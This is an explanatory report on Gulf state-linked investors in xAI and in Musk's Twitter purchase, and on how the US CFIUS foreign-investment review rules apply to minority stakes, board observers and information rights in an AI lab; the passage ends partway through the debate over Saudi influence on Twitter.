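# Gulf sovereign investors in xAI and foreign influence over a US frontier AI lab

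## The investors, the company and what a minority stake can carry

xAI is a US artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It develops Grok, a family of large language models that competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and it counts the US military among its customers. Since 2024 it has raised part of its money from investors that belong to the governments of Qatar, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, or stand close to them. None of them controls the company. The practical question is what a foreign state can see, decide or demand when it owns a small part of a lab that trains frontier models, the most capable of their day. Could a fund in Doha read plans and accounts that xAI does not publish? Could Riyadh block a sale of the company, or Abu Dhabi ask for a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let whoever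 has them run it?

### From Twitter to SpaceX

Three of Musk's companies come into the story, and each in turn absorbed the one before.

- October 2022: Musk buys Twitter, with Saudi and Qatari money among the funds behind him. He later renames it X.
- 9 March 2023: X.AI Corp. files its articles of incorporation in Nevada, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal. Musk announces the company in July and releases the first Grok in November.
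- 28 March 2025: xAI acquires X's parent company, a date that Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* takes from SpaceX's prospectus.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbs xAI.
- 12 June 2026: SpaceX completes its initial public offering and its shares begin trading on Nasdaq, as Arab News reported in *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026).

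At each takeover, an investor could roll over its stake by exchanging its old shares for shares in the buyer. An investor that bought into Twitter in 2022 could therefore own SpaceX shares today.

The February 2026 merger also moved the stakes into a much larger government contractor. *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes a rocket maker with lucrative government contracts taking over a company with billions of dollars in debt. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) allows for a possible notice to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which supervises companies that hold classified contracts.

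### Who the investors are

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is the clearest case of a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns. QIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), a report against a voluntary code for such funds, sets out its chain of command. QIA answers to a Supreme Council, which the Amir chairs and which endorses the investment policy. The Amir also appoints the board and the chief executive. He reshuffled the board in March 2026 and made Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saud Al-Thani chairman, according to The Peninsula's *Amir reconstitutes Board of Directors of Qatar Investment Authority* (2026). The finance minister and the minister of state for energy also sit on the board, as Doha News reported in *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board* (2026).

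QIA's main job is to invest Qatar's surpluses for future generations. It must also support the Qatari economy and steady it in a crisis. A separate board committee oversees its investments in the United States. QIA says it makes investment decisions on purely economic grounds, "without political considerations". The fund's structure neither confirms nor disproves this, because it shows who could give an order but not whether anyone has.

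Oman's fund, the Oman Investment Authority (OIA), is also a sovereign wealth fund. A royal decree created it in 2020 and placed it under the Council of Ministers. According to OIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), the finance minister chairs its board, which also includes the energy and agriculture ministers and one independent member from Singapore. But Oman's Foreign Ministry, in *Royal Order appoints Board of Directors for International Financial Centre* (2026), called a different man, Abdulsalam Al Murshidi, the chairman of OIA. The discrepancy most likely comes from translation, since one Arabic title can mean either "president" or "chairman".

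OIA's mandate puts returns first, but the decree also requires it to help carry out government policy in sectors that Oman wants to develop. Inc. Arabia reported in *OIA Pumps Undisclosed Investment In Elon Musk’s xAI* that the fund already owned part of SpaceX when it bought into xAI.

The UAE's investor, MGX, is harder to classify. Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council announced it in March 2024, seven weeks after the country's president set up the council. The UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Mubadala and G42 as MGX's founding partners. Mubadala is one of Abu Dhabi's three main sovereign wealth funds. G42 is an AI company within a business empire controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother, according to Capital Brief's *Abu Dhabi unveils AI investment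 firm, aims to surpass US$100b AUM*.

Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX and, according to *Abu Dhabi forms global technology investment company* in Middle East AI News, the council that created it. MGX's first board included the heads of Mubadala, G42 and Abu Dhabi's finance department. Tahnoon was the UAE's national security adviser when MGX launched, and no other investor in xAI had a chairman so close to a state's security apparatus. The Edge Malaysia cited unnamed people who said MGX's first money came from Abu Dhabi's government. But the officials who announced MGX named its partners and not its owners, so "state-backed investment company" is a safer description than "sovereign wealth fund".

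There is more than one Saudi investor. The oldest, Kingdom Holding Company, is not a sovereign wealth fund. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal founded and chairs the company, and its shares have traded on the Saudi exchange since 2007. He owns 78.13% and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 16.8%, according to Zawya's *Saudi Kingdom Holding FY 2025 net profit soars 73%*. PIF paid $1.5 billion for its stake, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Saudi PIF Acquires 16.8% of Kingdom Holding Company*.

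Kingdom Holding joined an xAI funding round in May 2024, which Fortune covered in *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024). The prince's money is separate from the state's, but the Saudi state, through PIF, had an indirect economic interest of about 17% in Kingdom Holding's xAI stock. That interest gave PIF no vote in xAI. The prince also personally owns 0.29% of SpaceX, separate from Kingdom Holding's stake, according to a company disclosure reported in Arab News' *Kingdom Holding says SpaceX stake could be worth nearly $6bn after IPO*.

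Humain is much closer to the government. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs PIF, launched it in May 2025 as a PIF-owned company that he would also chair. The launch statement, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (OMalia, 2025), is on file with the US Justice Department because FTI, a consultancy, distributed it in the United States on PIF's behalf. Humain is an operating company, not a fund. It builds data centres, offers Arabic language models and also invests in other AI companies.

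Humain has reasons to own xAI stock beyond the return, and it presented its purchase as an extension of a partnership with xAI to build computing capacity in Saudi Arabia. PIF no longer owns all of Humain. The state-controlled oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% in November 2026, leaving PIF with 51%, as Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*.

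It is harder to establish whether any state outside the Gulf has also invested. Private companies raise money in lettered rounds, and each round usually sells its own series of preferred stock. Nagraj's *Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding and Qatar's QIA among investors in $6bn funding* lists QIA, OIA, MGX and Kingdom Holding in the Series C round of December 2024, and no other state investor. For the Series E round of January 2026, xAI (2026) lists QIA and MGX alongside private American firms, and no state fund from outside the Gulf.

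Neither list is complete. xAI's January announcement mentioned "other key partners" without naming them. It also omitted Humain, which made a large investment in that round but announced it only after the SpaceX merger. The lists don't cover xAI's Series D either. State money can also enter through a private fund, in which case only the fund's name appears.

On the public record, the state investors in xAI's own funding rounds all came from the Gulf, though the investor lists have gaps and there may be others. Singapore's state investors GIC and Temasek both put money into xAI's American rival Anthropic, as TechNode Global reported. Temasek has one link to xAI, but it is not a shareholding. Pakistan Today, in *Singapore’s Temasek joins Microsoft and BlackRock-backed AI investment group* (2025), reported that Temasek and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund had joined a partnership that finances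 data centres and energy facilities and also includes xAI.

### What a stake can carry

A private company can decide almost freely how much power its shares carry, most familiarly through voting rights. xAI had high-vote, low-vote and limited-voting stock at the time of the merger, so 5% of the shares could carry much less than 5% of the votes. Share counts in the merger agreement show that Series C and Series E together made up about 17% of all xAI shares outstanding on 30 January 2026, which suggests that investors in those rounds were far from a majority. American investors such as Fidelity and Nvidia had also bought into both rounds. The 17% is not an upper limit on Gulf ownership, however, because some Gulf investors also held stock from Series B or from the Twitter purchase.

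A board seat gives an investor more influence than the votes attached to most minority stakes. Directors choose the chief executive, approve large contracts and see the company's internal papers. A board observer may attend meetings and read the same papers but may not vote, which suits an investor that mainly wants information. At the end of January 2026 xAI had a "sole director", so no Gulf investor can have had a seat alongside Musk's at that point. The body of the merger agreement does not name the director, though Musk signed for xAI as its president. This does not rule out Gulf investors having had seats on earlier boards or having had observers.

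Information rights are a shareholder's contractual rights to receive non-public company information. They usually cover annual and quarterly accounts and a budget, and sometimes include a right to visit and question management. An ordinary clause of this kind gives no right to source code or model weights, although a contract could add one. Even financial information can be sensitive when the shareholder has money in a competitor, as MGX does in OpenAI. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MGX's board reviewed its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI in May 2026.

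Some investors can also veto a short list of decisions. For instance, a company may need the consent of the holders of a series of preferred stock before it changes the terms of their shares, issues more of that series or sells itself for less than they paid. For the SpaceX merger, xAI needed a majority of all its votes and a separate majority of the preferred stock's votes, so the preferred holders could have stopped the deal if enough of them had acted together.

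Series C and Series E made up about 26% of the preferred shares by number. Unless those shares carried extra votes, their buyers could not have blocked the merger on their own. xAI also stated that the merger needed no other vote by any class or series, so Series C and Series E holders had no separate vote, though xAI might have promised one investor a consent right by contract.

Finally, an investor may have the right to buy into later rounds, usually enough to keep its percentage from shrinking. This gives it no say in the company, but it guarantees a place in rounds that other investors are competing to join. xAI told SpaceX that it owed nobody new shares beyond staff awards, a few warrants and Series E stock it had already promised, which suggests that few investors, if any, still held this right by then.

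A company's charter normally sets out the votes and class vetoes. Other rights tend to be in investor agreements and side letters, which are contracts with particular shareholders that a private company seldom publishes. xAI gave SpaceX a complete list of its contracts with shareholders about their stock, but the list is in a separate disclosure letter, not in the body of the merger agreement. xAI's statements about votes and share rights, including that it was party to no voting agreement, were also subject to any exceptions in that letter.

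An investor's name in a funding announcement shows very little about what the investor holds. xAI gave no individual amounts for Series E and did not separate debt from equity, as Bloomberg noted in *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), so the announcement alone does not establish that everyone listed received shares. Humain did claim to hold shares, calling itself a "significant minority shareholder", but that describes the size of its stake and not the rights attached to it. Those rights matter in US law as well as in the boardroom, because a board seat, an observer or access to unpublished technical information can bring even a small foreign stake under national-security review.

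## 2018 to 2020: minority stakes come under US security review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), created in 1975, reviews foreign investments for national-security risk. The Treasury Department chairs it, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, along with two offices that work for the president. CFIUS can clear a deal or attach conditions to it, but only the president can block one.

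Until 2018, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreign buyer control of a US business, meaning the power to make its important decisions. A foreign investor without that power could buy a small stake in a start-up, sit in on its board meetings and study its technology without CFIUS review. Supporters of a new law, led in the Senate by John Cornyn of Texas, argued that Chinese investors were using such stakes to obtain technology with military uses. Congress then passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which became law on 13 August 2018.

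FIRRMA kept CFIUS's power over control transactions, which are deals in any sector that could let a foreign person decide important matters of a US business. It added power over some minority stakes and some real estate purchases. Congress also reaffirmed that the United States was open to foreign investment, and said CFIUS should not consider the national interest where no security question arises, according to the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). Although the bill's supporters talked mostly about China, the new power covers investors from almost every country, including Qatar.

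Treasury began testing the new power on a limited set of technology companies in November 2018. The full rules (31 CFR part 800) took effect on 13 February 2020.

### Four questions about a deal

To work out whether CFIUS can review a purchase of shares, a reader can go through these questions in order:

1. Is the buyer a foreign person?
2. Could the buyer gain control of the US business?
3. If not, is the target a TID US business, meaning one that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data?
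4. If it is, does the stake bring access to unpublished technical information, a board or observer seat, or involvement in certain decisions?

CFIUS can always review a deal that could give a foreign buyer control. It can review a foreign minority stake without control only if the deal passes both of the last two tests, which makes it a covered investment.

The rules define "foreign person" to include foreign governments, citizens and companies, and any entity that one of them controls. A Gulf fund's Delaware subsidiary is therefore also a foreign person. In one official example, a company is a foreign person because the law that established it gives a foreign state the right to appoint its board. QIA clearly qualifies, since the Amir appoints its board, and the other Gulf investors in xAI are foreign persons too.

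Investors from a few "excepted" states are exempt from the rules on minority stakes, though not from those on control. The list began with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and New Zealand joined in 2022. No Gulf state is on it. A Gulf fund could not easily qualify by investing through a British company, because the company generally loses the exemption if an investor from a non-excepted state holds 10% or more of its votes.

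The Treasury Department defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not the holder uses that power. No fixed percentage of shares amounts to control. An investor with 7% of a company has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts, and an investor with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only standard shareholder protections does not have control.

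Those standard protections include the rights to block a sale of substantially all the company's assets, to block changes to the investor's own class of stock, and to buy new shares to avoid dilution. Start-ups commonly give these rights to buyers of preferred stock, so owning preferred stock in a lab like xAI would not normally amount to control.

Several small investors can control a company together. Five unrelated foreign investors who hold half the votes between them have control if they have even an informal arrangement to act in concert, but not otherwise. CFIUS also considers whether the same state controls more than one of the investors. Buying into the same funding round, as QIA, OIA and MGX did in December 2024, would not by itself show that investors had agreed to act together.

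The rules exempt passive investors with 10% or less of the votes. To count as passive, a buyer must have no plan to exercise control, no right that would give it control and none of the access or governance rights in the fourth question. An investor with 5% of the votes and one of eleven board seats does not qualify, because the seat is a governance right.

The buyer must also have no purpose other than passive investment. Humain could have trouble meeting this condition because it presented its xAI purchase as an extension of a commercial partnership. Even without the exception, a deal would come under review only if CFIUS found either possible control or both a TID US business and one of the listed rights.

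The three ways a target company can qualify as a TID US business include performing certain functions for critical infrastructure on an official list, such as some pipelines and internet exchange points. A company can also qualify by holding sensitive personal data on US citizens, such as identifiable health, location or biometric data. For most kinds of data, it must have held data on more than a million people in the past year, aim to hold data on that many as part of its main business, or tailor its products to US security agencies or their staff. Private messages between users also count if carrying them is a primary purpose of the service.

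Finally, a company can be a TID US business because it produces, designs, tests or develops a critical technology. The definition, reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal regulations, relies mainly on existing lists of weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and goods under export control, and does not mention artificial intelligence. An AI lab therefore develops a critical technology only if one of those lists covers something it makes, and the lists can change. Whether xAI was a TID US business depends on its technology and on the user data it held, including the data it gained with X.

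Even a tiny stake in a TID US business is a covered investment if it gives the buyer a board seat, a board observer seat, the right to nominate a director, or access to material nonpublic technical information. Financial information about the company's performance does not count as technical information, so a shareholder can usually receive accounts without bringing its stake under review. A notice that the company has finished a prototype does not count either, if it contains no technical detail.

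The definition of technical information covers only information about critical infrastructure and information needed to make a critical technology, which leaves a gap for AI. If a lab is a TID US business only because of its users' data, and its models are on no control list, then on the wording of the rule an investor could receive unpublished training methods, or even model weights, without meeting the test for access to technical information. An observer seat at the same lab would meet the separate test for board rights.

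An investor without a veto is still involved in decisions if it has the right to be consulted or to give advice, even if it never uses that right. The decisions must concern critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and can include research budgets, cybersecurity and strategic partnerships. Voting ordinary shares does not count as involvement. CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* gives the example of a foreign company whose 4% stake in a US manufacturer is a covered investment because it comes with the right to be consulted on licensing a critical technology.

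An investor can gain these rights after it buys its shares. If it buys 10% with no special rights and the company later gives it a board seat, CFIUS may review the change even though no shares have changed hands.

### Foreign money in American funds

Much of the money invested in start-ups comes through funds. A general partner runs each fund and chooses its investments, while limited partners supply most of the money. A Gulf state can be a limited partner in an American fund that owns part of an AI lab.

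Such an indirect stake is not a covered investment, even if the foreign partner sits on the fund's advisory board, provided it meets the conditions in *Specific clarification for investment funds*, from the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The general partner must not be a foreign person and must manage the fund exclusively. Neither the advisory board nor the foreign partner may control the fund's decisions, and the foreign partner may not have the power to dismiss the general partner on its own. The foreign partner must also have none of the access or governance rights at the lab itself.

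A state can therefore supply a large part of an American fund's money without bringing its indirect stake under CFIUS review. But if the fund gives that state unpublished technical information about a critical technology, the state's indirect investment becomes a covered investment.

### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file because a deal that CFIUS has cleared is generally safe from a second review, unless someone gave CFIUS false information or broke a condition. But for some deals, the parties must submit a declaration or a full notice at least 30 days before completion. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* sets out two triggers for this requirement.

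One trigger for mandatory filing applies when the US business makes a critical technology that it would need US government authorisation to export to the buyer. Even if no export is planned, the parties must check whether one would need a licence for the country where the buyer has its principal place of business. A large shareholder in the buyer can also set off the trigger. The parties must generally ignore exceptions that would let the company export without a licence, but a few exceptions do remove the duty to file. This trigger applies to covered investments as well as control transactions, so it has no minimum stake. The original version depended on a list of industries, which Treasury replaced with the licence test in September 2020.

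The parties must also file if a foreign buyer acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID US business and the governments of a single foreign state hold at least 49% of the votes in the buyer. Each holding counts as a "substantial interest." Excepted states are exempt.

QIA meets the 49% threshold because Qatar owns it, but it could buy 24% of a lab's votes without setting off this trigger. PIF's 16.8% stake in Kingdom Holding would not be enough to give the Saudi state a substantial interest in that company. The trigger was therefore poorly suited to catching the small stakes that investors usually buy in funding rounds. CFIUS can waive the trigger for an investor that shows it has cooperated in the past and that its government does not direct its investments. CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2025.

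### A 2% stake, with and without an observer

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf state buys a 2% voting stake in an American AI lab. The lab holds identifiable health and location data on several million Americans, so it is a TID US business.

In the first version, the fund receives shares and yearly accounts but no other rights. It is a foreign person, but a 2% stake with no special powers does not let it control the lab. The accounts are not technical information, and the fund has no board rights or involvement in decisions. CFIUS therefore has no jurisdiction over the purchase, and the parties have nothing to file. This would be true even if the stake cost several billion dollars, because jurisdiction does not depend on the price.

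In the second version, the lab also lets the fund send an observer to board meetings. The purchase is now a covered investment, even though the observer cannot vote and may never attend. The result is the same in an official example, reprinted by CustomsMobile, of a 4% stake in a company that makes a critical technology. A passive purchase of 7% on the open market, with no such rights, is not a covered investment.

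The observer seat makes the deal reviewable, but the parties do not necessarily have to file. The fund's 2% stake is far below the 25% threshold, so a filing would be mandatory only if the lab made a critical technology that it would need authorisation to export to the fund's home country. Otherwise the parties could file voluntarily, or close the deal and risk CFIUS asking about it later.

If the lab were not a TID US business, CFIUS could review the observer version only if the fund's rights might amount to control. Whether an observer seat triggers review can therefore depend on the lab's TID status.

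### How a review works

The parties can submit either a short declaration or a full written notice. A declaration starts a 30-day assessment. At the end, CFIUS may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review itself or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration alone.

A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If CFIUS needs longer, it can open an investigation of up to 45 more days, and in extraordinary circumstances it can add another 15. If CFIUS refers the deal to the president, he then has 15 days to decide. The process takes at most 120 days in total, but it can take longer if the parties withdraw their notice and file again. A lapse in government funding, like the one from 1 October to 12 November 2025, also pauses the deadlines.

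If a deal could give a foreign government control of a US business, CFIUS must go on to an investigation unless it determines that the deal will not impair national security. A 2% stake with an observer seat would not normally give a government control, even if it owned the whole fund. CFIUS also considers an investor's ties to third parties, so a fund from a friendly state could still cause concern if it had close links to an unfriendly one. In 2025, Treasury began a pilot programme to speed up reviews for investors it already knows.

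CFIUS can also review deals that nobody filed, however long ago they closed, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. Its staff look for such deals in press reports, commercial databases, public tips and classified intelligence. But the deals must fall within CFIUS's jurisdiction, and a foreign state's stake does not do so just because it is large or attracts political attention.

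When CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement or impose conditions. These may limit what technical information the company shares with the investor, restrict contact between them, or require US approval before the investor increases its stake or rights. The company may also have to appoint a government-approved security officer. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year. Companies with classified contracts face a separate test of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).

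If no conditions would resolve the security risk, CFIUS may refer the deal to the president, who can prohibit it or order the investor to sell its stake. The president must announce the decision publicly. Parties often abandon a deal before CFIUS refers it.

With limited exceptions, CFIUS must keep the information that parties give it confidential, including the fact that they filed. A company may announce its own filing, but otherwise the public may never learn that CFIUS reviewed a deal, cleared it or attached conditions. Public silence about the Gulf stakes in xAI is therefore weak evidence of whether CFIUS cleared the purchases or nobody ever filed.

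### What the filing figures show

CFIUS received 140 declarations and 207 notices in 2025, for a total of 347 filings, according to its latest annual report to Congress, released on 7 August 2026 (Clifford Chance, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). At least 51 of the declarations were mandatory. CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations without requiring a full notice and asked for one in 36 cases.

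CFIUS opened investigations into 114 of the 207 notices. Parties withdrew 61 notices and later refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven of them after CFIUS either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions that the parties would not accept. CFIUS cleared 15 notices with a mitigation agreement or order. Presidential decisions covered two deals from that year's filings. In the ten years from 2016, parties filed 2,263 notices and presidents issued only nine decisions.

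CFIUS identified thousands of possible unfiled deals in 2025, but examined only 90 closely enough to decide whether to open an inquiry. It opened 62 inquiries and requested nine filings. Clifford Chance thinks the autumn government shutdown probably contributed to a drop in inquiries. CFIUS also formally found twice that parties had broken the mandatory filing rules. An unfiled minority stake therefore seems unlikely to lead to a request to file, although CFIUS may focus on the deals that worry it most.

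The annual report also counts filings by the investor's home country:

| Home country | Notices, 2023 | Notices, 2024 | Notices, 2025 | Declarations, 2023 | Declarations, 2024 | Declarations, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UAE | 22 | 21 | 18 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Qatar | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kuwait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bahrain | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
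| Oman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Investors from the UAE submitted 61 notices in three years, compared with 62 from Japan and 92 from China, which had the most. These totals count a deal again when the parties refile it. Of the 2025 filings that involved critical technology companies, eight had investors from the UAE, one from Saudi Arabia and one from Qatar.

CFIUS does not name the companies involved in filings, so it is unclear whether any of the Emirati, Saudi or Qatari filings concerned xAI. Oman has no entry for 2023, 2024 or 2025, although OIA bought xAI stock in December 2024. Most likely nobody filed over that purchase. Not filing would have been lawful if neither trigger for a mandatory declaration applied. But OIA may have bought through an entity that CFIUS counted under another country, or CFIUS may have received a filing and decided that the deal was outside its jurisdiction.

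## 2022 to 2023: Saudi and Qatari money in the purchase of Twitter

Musk made his bid for Twitter two years after the new CFIUS rules took effect. The Saudi and Qatari money behind it started a public argument over whether a foreign minority stake in one of his companies needed a security review.

### From rejection to rollover

Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding first invested $300 million in Twitter in 2011, before Twitter went public, and received more than 3% of the company, according to Axios' *Elon Musk and Twitter's Saudi situation* (2022). In 2015 the prince doubled his investment within about six weeks, reaching 30.1 million shares, Fortune (2015) reported.

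When Musk offered $54.20 a share in April 2022, Alwaleed rejected the bid in a tweet, according to the news site Spill. He thought it undervalued the company. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Twitter Investors Include Saudi Prince, Jack Dorsey, Qatar* reports that he joined the bid at the same price three weeks later and called Musk "an excellent leader". In his securities filings, he gave no reason for the change except that he wanted to keep an investment in Twitter.

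Musk bought Twitter through a new holding company, X Holdings I, Inc. Ordinary shareholders received $54.20 in cash for each share, but on 4 May 2022 Prince Alwaleed agreed that he and Kingdom Holding would instead roll over all their Twitter shares into X Holdings. Together they held 34,948,975 shares, or 4.6% of Twitter, according to Alsaud's *Schedule 13D* (2022), which the prince filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under his family name. He had pledged 23.6 million of the shares as collateral and promised to release them from the pledge before the deal closed.

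The Saudi shares were worth $1.89 billion at Musk's price. A form published by the SEC (2022) shows how the prince and his company divided them. Musk (2022) disclosed Qatar's commitment in a list of co-investors in *Amendment No. 6 to Schedule 13D*, the day after they signed.

| Investor | Contribution | Value | Share of Twitter before the deal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prince Alwaleed, personally | 30,100,078 shares | $1.63 billion | 3.9% |
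| Kingdom Holding | 4,848,897 shares | $263 million | 0.6% |
| Qatar Holding | Cash | $375 million | Not stated |

Kingdom Holding reported a matching figure of 986 million riyals to the Saudi exchange, according to Argaam's *Kingdom Holding rolls over 4.85 mln shares in Twitter* (2022).

The Saudi side put in no new cash but gave up $1.89 billion that it could have taken. About 86% of that belonged to the prince personally. He still reported owning 95% of Kingdom Holding on 18 May 2022, so PIF must have bought most or all of its stake in the company after he promised the Twitter shares to Musk. When the Twitter deal closed, PIF owned 16.9% of Kingdom Holding, according to NDTV's *US Lawmaker Urges Probe Into Saudi Arabia's Stake in Twitter*. The Saudi state's indirect interest in Musk's new company, held through PIF, was therefore only about $44 million.

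Qatar's money came more directly from the state. Qatar Holding is QIA's main investment subsidiary, according to The New Arab's *Qatar fund contributes $375m to Elon Musk's Twitter buyout*. Axios reported that Qatar was also rolling over existing shares, but Musk's filing listed its $375 million among the cash commitments. Both accounts may be partly right, because under the filing's terms some investors on the cash list could pay in Twitter shares. QIA also filed a Schedule 13D on Twitter in May 2022, according to the SEC's *Form SC 13D* (2022). Investors file that form if they own more than 5% of a listed company or belong to a group that does, so QIA probably owned some Twitter stock.

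The deal closed on 27 October 2022. Alsaud's *Schedule 13D (Amendment No. 1)* (2022) reports that the prince and Kingdom Holding were together the second-largest investor in the holding company, which Musk majority-owned and controlled, but does not give their percentage. The usual estimates, about 4% for the Saudi holders and 5% with Qatar included, match their contributions divided by the full $44 billion price. Lenders financed part of that price, so the investors' share of the equity was probably somewhat higher.

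Brookings instead calculated shares of the $7.14 billion that Musk's co-investors had committed by May. Saudi investors accounted for 27% and Qatar for 5%. Brookings linked another 10% to the UAE, but that money came from Vy Capital, a Dubai investment firm, not from a state fund.

### What the investors could see and decide

The securities filings say little about shareholder rights. The standard letter for co-investors, the SEC's *Equity Financing Commitment* (2022), left those rights to a term sheet, which Musk did not file, and to agreements that the parties would negotiate later. Musk could reduce any investor's commitment in his "sole discretion", while investors needed his holding company's consent to reduce their own. Alwaleed's signed version, on the contract website Law Insider (2022), also refers to a term sheet without reproducing it.

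Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, rolled over his shares too. His contract, the *Rollover and Contribution Agreement* (Law Insider, 2022), gave him the rights "applicable to such Investor" in a separate stockholders' agreement. That wording allows different investors to have different rights.

The Information's *Musk Will Have Absolute Control Over Twitter, Documents Show* describes a draft shareholders' agreement that the publication's reporters obtained. The draft gave Musk absolute authority over key decisions, including "sole discretion" over whether to sell the company or take it public. The parties could have changed the draft before signing, but it is consistent with the prince's statement after closing that Musk controlled the holding company. No public document gives either Gulf investor a board seat, an observer or a veto.

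The Saudi and Qatari investors may have had better access to information than other shareholders. Days after the deal closed, The Washington Post reported, in an article that the Press Herald reprinted, that large investors had made confidential agreements about their roles and what they could see. The Post said investors who put in $250 million or more had priority access to information about Twitter's finances and potentially its users.

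Based on the amounts in Musk's May filing, ten of his 19 co-investors met that threshold: Alwaleed's group, Qatar Holding, Larry Ellison's trust, Sequoia, Vy Capital, Binance, Andreessen Horowitz, Aliya Capital, Fidelity and Brookfield. Kingdom Holding's shares were worth $263 million, so it would have qualified even without the prince's personal holding. If the report is right, the Gulf investors got this access because of the size of their investments, as did several American firms.

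The evidence for the threshold is thin, however. The Post attributed it to unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, and Musk and his lawyer did not immediately respond to the newspaper. No public filing confirms or contradicts the figure. The Post also noted that some investors' contracts might contain exceptions that kept information from them. The Saudi and Qatari investors could probably see more about Twitter's finances than small shareholders could, but it is unknown whether they could see anything about its users.

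Specialists disagreed about what such access would mean for CFIUS. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a former CFIUS staff member, told the Post that a right to nonpublic information would give the committee jurisdiction. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security thought a full review would need more than inside information about Twitter's strategy and financial health (CNAS, 2022). Her view is closer to the rules, under which financial information does not count. A say in how Twitter handled its users' data would have made a stronger case for a review.

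### Calls for a review

Six regulatory lawyers told Reuters in May 2022 that the foreign investors could give CFIUS an opening to examine the purchase (BusinessLIVE, *Musk's new Twitter funding may face US regulatory scrutiny*, 2022). Unnamed sources in the article the Press Herald reprinted said FBI officials also looked into counterintelligence risks that spring.

The investors do not seem to have thought that they had to file with CFIUS. The Saudi holders stated in their commitment letter that the commitment required no filing with any government authority. This is weak evidence that they had studied the CFIUS rules, because the standard letter for all investors contained the same sentence. But the Saudi letter also had an additional clause, which required Alwaleed's companies to get consent before passing their commitment to an affiliate if doing so might require extra approval under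 foreign-investment laws. The lawyers had therefore at least considered those laws.

On 31 October, four days after the deal closed, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut asked Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen for an immediate CFIUS review. Murphy (2022) argued that the committee's powers covered minority stakes in companies with sensitive personal data, and that any Saudi influence over Twitter's operations deserved examination. The American Economic Liberties Project, a left-leaning campaign group, had called for an investigation the week before, but it was more concerned about Musk's dependence on China.

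A Treasury Department spokesperson said that CFIUS would take all necessary action within its authority and does not comment on deals that it "may or may not be reviewing". The Post's unnamed sources said that Treasury staff had begun to check whether they had the power to review the purchase. The work was early and fairly routine and had not yet reached the cabinet members on the committee.

At a press conference on 9 November, President Biden said that Musk's relationships with other countries were worth looking at, though he was not suggesting that Musk had done anything improper. An interview republished by Senator Chris Murphy's office described Biden as seeming to agree with the senator. Biden's remark gave an inquiry political support, but it was not an order to CFIUS.

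In mid-November, Yellen said she saw "no basis" to investigate the purchase. The same week, Bloomberg reported that officials were asking for details of Musk's private agreements with foreign investors, including Alwaleed and QIA, and wanted to know whether those investors could access users' private data. TechYes (2022) covered both. At the end of the month, Yellen said she had misspoken and that it would be appropriate for the Treasury to look at any such risks.

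There is no public record of CFIUS opening or closing a formal review of the purchase, and no president has issued an order on it. CFIUS's confidentiality rules could have hidden a review and its outcome. Former officials who spoke to the Post did not expect a review to undo the takeover. Andrew Grotto, who worked on cybersecurity under Obama and Trump, thought CFIUS could make the parties rewrite the information rights.

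### The argument over Saudi influence

Murphy based his case on how the Saudi government treats its critics, including those abroad. He cited the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and Twitter's suspension of 88,000 accounts tied to a disinformation campaign backed by the Saudi government. He feared that Saudi influence could lead to censorship or expose dissidents who used the platform, and that a foreign power might interfere with American officials' messages on Twitter.

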